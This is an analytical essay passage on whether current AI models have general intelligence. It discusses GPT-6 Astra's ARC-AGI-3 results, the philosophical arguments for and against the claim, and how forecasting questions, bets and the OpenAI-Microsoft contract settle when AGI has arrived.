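Astra's 99.9% required both a better model and a better harness. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference due to the model. Better memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, though on a different set of games. The news site TNW's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore too strong, but TNW rightly objected to reports, including one of its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Standard harness.

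van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a language model plus its harness, and the definition fits this case well. The parameters don't change while Astra plays, so whatever it learns about a game has to be stored somewhere else. The adapter contains no information about the games. It only preserves what Astra has already worked out, and nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by erasing her memory after each move. The ability to work out the rules therefore lies in the model, while the ability to learn a whole game belongs to the model and its memory together.

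ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That is reasonable to expect of a system that takes good notes, and Astra's were already impressive. It invented a compact shorthand for object positions and planned moves. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run programs. It built a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and moving patrols, so ordinary software accounts for part of its performance in that game.

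People don't find the games trivial either. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of them, but OpenAI estimates from the public records of play that the average tester scored 48%. Both can be true, since some people can solve a game that others don't finish. To set its baseline, ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions on each level among those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. This result is more impressive because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up.

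A system can't have memorised the solutions to new games, but it could have practised on similar ones. ARC Prize offers 25 public games, and a company could generate thousands more like them for training. The scores show that Astra can master a new game of this kind. They don't settle whether it learns as efficiently as a person, because the human testers had no such practice.

The scores are much weaker evidence about tasks outside such games, which have fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's record with many proposed tests of general intelligence, and notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the abilities they cover. The result is also a reason to be cautious about older negative findings. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and anyone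 who had taken that score as a limit of language models would have had to abandon the view within months.

### Do these experiments go beyond behaviour?

Most of these experiments don't examine how a model produces its answers. Mancoridis and colleagues compare some of a model's answers with others, and ARC Prize counts moves. Vafa and colleagues come closer to examining how their models work, since they retrain the models and see what they learn, but they too record only inputs and outputs. A big enough version of Block's lookup table would pass a consistency test and do well on ARC-AGI-3.

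A wider range of behaviour is still much better evidence, because no real machine could hold such a table. The more varied and unpredictable the second task is, the fewer shortcuts would let a model succeed at both tasks.

These tests also do not need a judge who can recognise general intelligence. A researcher can use the rules of rhyme to check whether two words rhyme, Newton's law to check a force, and the rules of the game to check whether the player has won.

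Only two kinds of evidence here go beyond a model's behaviour under test. Probes and circuits provide evidence about its internal workings, and the audit of SWE-bench Verified provides evidence about its training. OpenAI did obtain the evidence about training through a behavioural test, by asking the models what they remembered.

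## The argument that deployed systems are already generally intelligent

Each of these experiments tests only a few abilities, but some researchers think the full range of what language models can do already shows that they are generally intelligent. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues made an early version of this claim in their 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which showed GPT-4 solving new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), responses to the paper divided much as psychologists had already divided over g, the general factor in human test scores.

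In the same year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, claimed that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers are far faster and more reliable. Unlike a narrow system, a general one can do tasks beyond those its engineers planned for. For example, they define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some. A model whose training data did not include the word could still answer "give" and "take".

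Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to tasks that people can describe in words and whose results they can measure. They also admitted that the models of 2023 could pass legal and medical qualifying exams without being fit to practise, because developers had often tuned them to the kinds of question asked.

### From human behaviour to machine intelligence

The claim reached the journal *Nature* in February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. The four of them work in philosophy, data science and linguistics. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

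1. Human beings are the clearest examples of general intelligence.
2. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
3. It would be unfair to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person.
4. Current language models do things that would be more than enough evidence if a person did them.
5. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

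In the University of California's account of the article, Erika Johnson quotes Chen's summary that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

For the fourth step, Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence. The first, which they call the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that the third is too much to ask because very few people reach it. For the first level, Johnson mentions the experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

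The levels run from easy to hard for people, but a machine may not find them hard in the same order. As with the exams that Mancoridis and colleagues discuss, a medal in mathematics is good evidence that a person can also label a drawing, but it may not be good evidence that a machine can. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one commenter described models that drew a possum well but pointed the label "ear" at its foot. Another replied that this was probably just an engineering problem, caused by how developers had attached vision to a language model. That may be right, but it supports the point about evidence, because people who can draw a possum don't confuse its ears and feet for that kind of reason.

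### Behaviour as evidence or as a definition

Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence of general intelligence, not as its definition, so a judge who took a lookup table to be generally intelligent because of its behaviour would be mistaken.

The evidence is meant to show general intelligence, which the article defines as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. "Sufficient" doesn't specify an amount, just as "large enough" doesn't specify the size of a model, but here the examples indicate how much is meant. Chen and colleagues, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, hold that humans have enough and a pocket calculator doesn't, and that any exact threshold between them would be arbitrary.

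This leaves open what an ability is. If having an ability just means succeeding reliably at the relevant tasks, then general intelligence is the same as general capability. Enough success would constitute general intelligence rather than be evidence for it, and a complete lookup table would count as generally intelligent. If an ability also requires understanding, then success alone doesn't establish that a system is generally intelligent.

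Chen and colleagues seem to lean towards the first view. Critics say that language models have no inner model of the world, and Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, which defines a world model by behaviour. Ali Hasan, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that this definition conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, which the article doesn't answer at that point.

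The argument also assumes that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues state this assumption and set aside the view that nobody has it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran considers this the important step. The assumption seems a reasonable starting point, provided that later evidence can correct the first judgements. The makers of the first thermometers similarly started from the feeling of hot and cold. It is harder to choose which human features to copy into the standard.

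### Deciding which human traits are inessential

Humans have bodies, pursue their own goals and learn language from far less text than a model does, but Chen and colleagues regard none of these traits as essential to general intelligence. For each trait, they describe a being that lacks it but that readers would still call intelligent. The physicist Stephen Hawking could hardly move. The Oracle of Delphi, as they imagine it, answers questions accurately but does nothing unless asked. A chess master who needed ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who needed a year.

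This method works only for readers who already know which beings are intelligent. The reasons for leaving a particular trait out of the definition of general intelligence therefore depend on prior judgements about intelligence, although this doesn't make the definition itself circular. The dependence does little harm in Hawking's case, since everybody agrees that he was intelligent. The Oracle is less clear, because a source of accurate answers that does nothing unless asked could also be Block's lookup table. Readers will call the Oracle intelligent if they imagine a wise priestess but not if they imagine a cabinet of stored replies, so the example supports the article's conclusion only for those who already assume that the Oracle is intelligent.

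The method also considers one trait at a time, so it doesn't show that a system could lack several of them at once and still be generally intelligent. Hawking, for example, could move very little, but he chose his own problems and had grown up with a working body. Will Conner objects at Daily Nous that the article seems to put Hawking in the same class as a brain in a vat, even though Hawking was an embodied person who acted on his own goals. Conner finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and thinks the Oracle example is too quick a reply to that idea.

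Daniel Story raises a related objection to the article, which begins with the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Some critics say that some of those tasks involve a body, and the article attributes this criticism to anthropocentric bias. Story finds this puzzling, because the definition was already centred on humans. A disembodied alien might be highly intelligent, but it wouldn't be an AGI by that definition if it lacked core human abilities.

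Chen and colleagues could reply, following Kripke, that humans only serve to pick out the property of general intelligence, which needn't include having hands. They could also say that controlling one's limbs isn't a cognitive task. Johnson's account includes a fair comparison with the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. Humans can't, and nobody thinks they are less generally intelligent because of it. These replies answer Story's objection only if Chen and colleagues replace the definition "almost all the tasks a human can do" with another account of which tasks matter.

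It would help to settle the list of essential traits before looking at what the machines can do. Otherwise, people might call a trait inessential just because current models lack it. For example, anyone who dismisses GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories needs a reason that would have seemed good before GPT-5 existed.

### Does it matter how a machine produced its answers?

Writing at Daily Nous, Maudlin objects to the claim that machines and people should be judged by the same standard of evidence. He thinks that behaviour is evidence of intelligence in a person partly because we know it comes from a normal human brain. He compares this with shopping for apples, where a glance is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If a shopper learned that many people had spent years making objects that look like apples, and that the shop might stock them, a glance would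 no longer be enough, because she would have another possible explanation for why something looked like an apple.

Invented numbers can illustrate his point. Suppose a student who understands a novel has a 90% chance of writing a good essay about it, and one who doesn't has a 1% chance. A good essay then multiplies the odds that the student understands the novel by 90. Suppose a language model also has a 90% chance if it understands the novel, but a 50% chance if it doesn't, because its training text contained thousands of essays on the book. The same essay then multiplies the odds that the model understands the novel by only 1.8. A teacher who began at even odds for both should end up 99% sure that the student understands the novel and 64% sure that the model does.

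Maudlin is therefore right that it can be fair to ask a machine for different evidence. The example also shows that the teacher should ask for an essay on an unpublished novel. A model without understanding will rarely write a good one, so a good essay will be much stronger evidence of understanding.

A commenter called krell_154 asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself. He said no, and gave the lookup table as his reason. His argument about evidence doesn't support an answer that strong, since, as Shieber argued, performance can be strong evidence even though the table is logically possible. Maudlin added that language models prove an unintelligent system that gives mostly good answers can fit inside the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

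Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had answered objections of this kind in 2023 by separating prescriptive criticism from empirical criticism. A prescriptive critic says that a system must pass the test and also work in a particular way. They reply that passing should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should improve the test. This is good advice about measuring what a machine can do, but it doesn't fully answer Maudlin, who objects that the same result can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on where it came from.

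His own standard has a gap as well. He says we attribute intelligence to others when we think they are doing something "appropriately similar" to what we do, but he also says that nobody yet understands how humans do it. Without knowing that, we can't tell which similarities are appropriate, except by saying they are the ones that matter for intelligence.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism of language models is enough to explain what they do, so there is no need to invoke intelligence as well. People formed the concept of intelligence by observing humans, whose minds they still don't fully understand, whereas engineers designed language models and know that they work by optimising the prediction of tokens. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that a machine's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can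 explain.

No machine that engineers understood could meet this condition, although Vannacci says he isn't claiming that AGI is impossible. By the same reasoning, people would stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of nerve cells. Two explanations of the same event can both be true. Electric currents fully explain why a calculator displays 12, but it also displays 12 because it added 5 and 7. "Token prediction" also describes the task that developers trained a model to do, so the term reveals little about the method the model learned.

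### Approximation and flexibility

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that Chen and colleagues mistake statistical approximation for intelligence. They argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that recent writers have weakened it to mean success on benchmarks or economically useful work. They also published a shorter reply in *Nature*.

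The history is more complicated than this, because Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to industrial and military work. Even so, anyone who replaces a demanding standard with an easier one should say so before claiming that machines have met it.

Their best argument concerns flexibility. They cite a study by Gu and colleagues in which medical models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after small changes to the test. A model that can answer without the key information is probably relying on some other clue, which may be absent with real patients. The February 2026 blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* gives Capraro's summary, that doing well on benchmarks is different from being able to handle novelty.

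Resembling general intelligence is different from having it, but more behaviour can show whether a system has it. Since Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote, GPT-6 Astra has learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which is the sort of evidence they said was missing. This doesn't settle whether it is generally intelligent, because such games are much simpler than an environment like a hospital.

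Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But an able graduate adds nothing to the economy until somebody hires her, and firms can take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. Chen and colleagues treat profitability as a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of it, which seems right.

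Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't, and could do so with photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that pigeons share our concept of a person. More recently, a comparison found that language models and human judges often agreed on how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts.

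From this they conclude that behavioural similarity alone gives "no insight" into the processes behind it. Their own example suggests otherwise, because the researchers found a difference that the final verdicts had hidden by observing how confident the models were, which is also behaviour. One would find out what pigeons understand about people in the same way, by giving the pigeons other tasks.

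Quattrociocchi and colleagues also run into difficulty when they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as a formal statement of what AGI originally meant, because that definition scores an agent only by the rewards it earns, whatever goes on inside it. They can require success in more environments, as the definition does, or a certain kind of process. Both requirements are reasonable, but a machine might meet one and fail the other.

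Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. Developers train models to produce text that looks thoughtful, then take the text as a sign of thought. This is a good reason to distrust such text as evidence, but it doesn't make a definition of AGI circular. A piano student who practises her exam piece for a year really can play it, but the examiner learns little about the rest of her playing until she sight-reads.

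Salvaggio prefers to say that a model that passes the bar exam "behaves as if" it knows the law. He accepts that this wording matters little for computer code, which either runs or doesn't. It matters more when someone wants comfort from a person who has been through the same thing, because a model may produce all the right sentences but hasn't been through anything. That difference between people and models is real, but it has more to do with experience than with general capability.

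### A tangle of abilities

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher Magnus faults the question in the title of Chen and colleagues' article. He describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and says that treating it as one thing has caused confusion since the early days of intelligence testing. He therefore answers yes in one sense and no in another. He also complains that the article moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*.

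Many useful words cover a varied set of things. The standard example, from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is "game", a word people use every day without a definition. The word works well until people have to classify something with only some of the usual features of a game. A commenter at Leiter Reports imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. Some people would say that this can't be a game because it involves no choices, and others would say that it must be one because the aliens do it for fun.

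Chen and colleagues' remark that there is no bright line doesn't fully resolve this. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but heights lie on a single scale, so people can at least agree about who is taller. Intelligence, as Magnus describes it, has many scales. In people, the abilities tend to rise and fall together, so one word describes them fairly well. A model that is brilliant at mathematics but forgets everything between conversations has a combination of abilities that people haven't had to apply the word to before. As with Morris and colleagues' levels, people could agree about all the model's results and still classify it differently, without anyone making a mistake.

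Another commenter at Leiter Reports says the argument is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its speed and path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. The commenter objects that models use far more data and energy than a person, so they ought to do better. But the cannon shot doesn't count as flight because the projectile can't turn round, land gently or stay up, not because of how much gunpowder it took. The comparison therefore supports testing a wide range of abilities more than it supports measuring the energy models use.

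### The claim that no machine could qualify

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible, a view they first set out in a book. If they are right, the argument that deployed systems are already generally intelligent is unsound. They reason that computers run algorithms, which carry out mathematical models. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social world, and mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour of those systems.

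Their more technical argument is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over many cases. Their simple example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5% per round, but a win followed by a loss multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If a huge number of players each started with £100, a few enormous winners would bring the average after 100 rounds to about £13,000, while a typical player would have about 50p.

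A learning program has a similar problem because it adjusts itself to do well on average over past data, and the next situation may come from a different distribution. A low training error therefore does not guarantee that the program will do well in a changing world.

A program may still succeed without a guarantee. Nobody can predict the next round of the gamble, but a player who stakes only a quarter of her money each time will multiply it by 1.125 when she wins and by 0.9 when she loses. A win and a loss together multiply her money by 1.0125, so she can expect to grow richer over a long run. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that real complex systems are much less regular than this gamble, but it still shows that a simple rule can cope with a non-ergodic process without a model of every path it might take.

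People also have to learn from the past in a changing world, and they manage without a mathematical model of it. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they accept that the brain, a physical system, can do this. They say that it responds adequately to new situations without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. But if a brain can do it without a complete model of the world, they need to explain why a machine could not. It is not enough to reply that mathematics cannot model the brain, because a machine might not need to copy the brain to be intelligent, just as aeroplanes do not need to copy birds to fly.

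Some opponents of Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. This is a good answer to proposals to copy a brain particle by particle, but companies that train language models are not trying to do that.

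Landgrebe and Smith also grant that flaws in benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified do not show that AGI is impossible. But they predict that machines will fail tests that researchers keep renewing with material absent from the training data. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are some evidence against this prediction, though they could reply that the games resemble material in Astra's training data.

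### "AGI has arrived"

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, two executives made the claim without offering any of this argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era". He said that people might look back on this period as the time when someone created AGI, potentially with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

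The only figures in Huang's post, as quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, are the number of years since ChatGPT and the number of Nvidia chips (over 100,000 for training Astra, with 400,000 more to come). None of these figures measures what Astra can do. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang had already announced AGI once that year, when he cited the popularity of AI agents. His financial interest in selling GPUs doesn't make his claim false, but without an argument, readers have only his authority to rely on.

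Companies also supply many of the definitions of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that this makes agreement less likely, because each company's definition becomes tied to what its best model can do. It mentions Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who has speculated that some models have already reached a kind of AGI and points out that Anthropic's model Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. Coding at that level is impressive, but it is a single skill, as chess was for Deep Blue.

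The AGI Society notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests researchers had already proposed. These include Turing's game, the Lovelace Test (whether a machine can create something its designers cannot explain from its design), the Wozniak Coffee Test (whether it can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen) and the Nilsson Employment Test (whether it can do the jobs people are paid to do). The list also includes ten tasks from Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to those tasks in his response to Huang.

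The results are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The comparison can't establish whether Astra is an AGI, because the society finds no test that researchers generally accept. It does show which definitions the available evidence supports and which nobody has checked.

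People who agree that AGI has arrived also disagree about when it did. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig date the main step to 2023. When the *Nature* article appeared, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini commented at Leiter Reports that its conclusion had been true for more than two years. Brockman dates the start of the AGI era to Astra. GPT-4 and Astra differ greatly in ability, so these people can hardly all be using the same standard.

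They may also be talking about different machines. Around the time of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid flow. If the proof is right, it might reach Chen and colleagues' third level of evidence. But OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had helped formalise and verify it. The AGI Society warned that the proof still needed independent scrutiny, and that Astra can't necessarily do what several systems did together. The same caution applies to the *Nature* article, whose conclusion is about "current LLMs" rather than a single model. If one model wins the medals and another writes the better stories, neither has shown that it can do both.

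## How forecasts and contracts decide that AGI has arrived

Brockman and Huang could announce AGI without saying what would have proved them wrong, but forecasters have to state a condition, because someone must later check whether the forecast came true. Suppose Ana predicts AGI by 2030 and Ben predicts that it won't arrive before 2040. In 2029 a company releases a model that writes excellent software but forgets every conversation. Unless Ana and Ben agreed on a condition beforehand, she can call the model AGI, he can deny it, and they can't settle who was right. Two companies whose contract changes when AGI arrives have the same problem, with money at stake.

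People outside the dispute must be able to check the condition that settles a forecast or contract, but it doesn't have to define general intelligence. It can be a criterion, as a jeweller's acid can test for gold without defining it. But a condition precise enough to check may leave out what the forecasters disagree about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect equally fast progress on benchmarks and still give very different dates for AGI, because some think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. The two might make the same bet on benchmark scores.

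### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Its easier question about AGI opened in January 2020. The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize.
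- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big".
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
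- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Nobody needs a theory of general intelligence to apply this list, so it isn't circular. The cap on SAT exams reduces the number of answers a model could have memorised, and the cap on hours of play rewards fast learning, as Chollet's definition does. To rule out a bundle of four specialist programs, the question requires a "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game.

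Metaculus now calls this question "weakly general AI", a fairer name because a machine could do all four things and still be useless in most jobs.

The clause about the Turing test is the hardest to apply. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that it is also the hardest to satisfy, because it is the only one of the four with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. The contest no longer takes place, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". The main question can still be resolved because it requires only a test "of the type", but someone has to decide which tests are similar enough. Jones and Bergen reported GPT-4.5's success in 2025, and the main question was still open in the second half of 2026.

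Under the original wording, either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers can settle the question. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

The harder question is about the "first general AI system". According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, from February 2026, the system must pass four tests, all of which at least some humans can pass. It must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and expose the machine. When connected to suitable robotic hardware, it must follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. It must average at least 90% on a set of exam questions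 in 57 subjects that Hendrycks and others compiled. Finally, it must score at least 90% on interview-level problems from the programming benchmark APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

On the forecasting site Manifold, the copy of the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires at least 75% in every subject as well as 90% on average. The February copy lacks the 75% minimum. Without it, a system that scored 92% in 56 subjects and zero in the other would pass with an average of 90.4%. The choice of whether to let a high average offset a very low score also arose over how to combine the scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery.

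Both questions combine behavioural resemblance with a list of tasks. A machine that could do any job but was obviously a machine would fail the Turing test clause. The date also depends on whether anyone chooses to try, because the question is when someone will devise, test and announce such a system. A company that could easily build one might see no profit in having it assemble a model Ferrari or pretend to be human.

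The table gives the community's median dates. The earliest comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

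The forecasters are far from certain. In the latest reading on Metaculus, the middle half of the forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the harder question. The medians have also moved a long way. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median for the easier question was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 about a year before the article, and January 2026 when the article was written. No system had settled the question by the end of that month.

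### A bet on the Turing test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The rules, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), require a much more thorough examination than any experiment so far. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text message for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours per trial, and everyone may invent a life story.

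The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. It therefore only has to do about as well as an ordinary human participant.

A session consists of at least three trials, but the general rules don't say how many the computer has to pass. Suppose each of the three judges has a 30% chance of taking it for human, and they decide independently. At least two of them will then take it for human in about 22% of trials. The computer's chance of meeting this condition is about 52% if it has to pass only one trial out of three, and about 1% if it has to pass all three. A committee has to write the detailed rules, and its decision could affect the result more than another year of progress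 in AI.

Kurzweil and Kapor each choose one member of that committee, or serve on it themselves, and those two members choose a third with a middle position. The committee then appoints the judges, so neither side can declare victory alone. Kurzweil and Kapor can also agree to change the general rules if they turn out to be inconsistent with Turing's intention of detecting "human-level intelligence in a machine". The committee can make such a change only if either man is unavailable. Applying this clause requires some view of what intelligence is, which reintroduces circularity, but this does no harm as long as the clause is used only to repair an obvious fault.

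Kurzweil has so far been cautious about claiming the money. When people announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he judged it inadequate, published a conversation with it and made no claim. He expects a long period of dubious claims before a program really passes.

In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters whether Kurzweil would win his bet that an AI will pass the test. Barnett also co-created the Direct Approach, which estimates the compute needed to pass a similar test. In October 2025 the Metaculus community gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. This forecast concerns imitation under demanding conditions, so passing the test would not show whether a machine could build the Ferrari.

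### A majority of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids choosing a particular test for AGI by asking its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The median answer was 80%. Assuming that such agreement happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

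Settling this question requires only polling the panelists and counting their votes. It doesn't depend on a contest or benchmark that may disappear before 2050, and the panelists can consider evidence that nobody thought of in 2026. They can also vote no if a company builds a machine that does very well on the listed tests but badly at everything else.

The vote by itself doesn't tell panelists what to look for. If AGI were simply whatever most panelists call AGI, as on a response-dependent account, panelists who wanted to be right would have to predict one another's votes, and the machine's abilities would be irrelevant. The institute avoids this circularity by describing a demanding standard. The system must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

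That gives the panelists something outside their own votes to assess, but they can still disagree about what counts as evidence. Suppose 40 of 100 panelists would accept excellent results on professional exams and realistic exercises, and the other 60 want to see a year of unsupervised work. A system with only the first kind of evidence would get 40 votes. If 11 lenient panelists replaced 11 of the stricter ones, it would get 51, and the forecast would close with a yes although the system had not changed. A majority can also be wrong that a system meets the standard, in which case the forecast would close with a yes even though AGI had not arrived.

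### What OpenAI and Microsoft agreed

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end at that point. OpenAI said its own board would decide. Since OpenAI would benefit from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, the board would have been ruling on its own company's obligations.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial threshold in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This condition isn't circular, and accountants could help to check it, though someone would still have to estimate what the systems could earn. But profit has little to do with generality. A program that only designed profitable drugs might earn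 $100 billion. A machine that could do every kind of mental work might earn nothing if its makers gave it away or a competitor sold the same service at cost. The threshold was presumably meant to protect investors, and it makes sense for that purpose.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a different arrangement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would continue to share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would include models made after AGI.

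Using a panel was a clear improvement on leaving the final decision to the board, because the board's side was making the claim. But the announcement didn't name the panelists and, like a bare vote, included no test for AGI. The fixed dates were a sensible precaution because they limited how much could depend on the panel's answer.

In April 2026 the companies went further and agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress. When Brockman said in September that he thought AGI had arrived, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right. The parties to a contract can replace a disputed term with a date because they mainly want to know who owes what, but forecasters still have to define AGI because they are trying to predict when it will arrive.

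### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, defines AGI-like systems by whether they could replace human workers. Its late 2023 survey asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about the "full automation of labor", when machines can perform every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern what machines could do, whether or not employers have adopted them.

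*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that the researchers gave the first a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave the second a 50% chance by 2116.

The 69-year gap is strange because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a nurse or an electrician does at work, so full automation should be possible by the same date. A job also involves combining tasks and taking responsibility for the result, which might explain part of the gap, but combining tasks is itself something a worker does, so "every task" should include it. More likely, the two phrases bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest a list of exercises like those in a benchmark, while "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon and plumber, and of everything that could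 go wrong in them.

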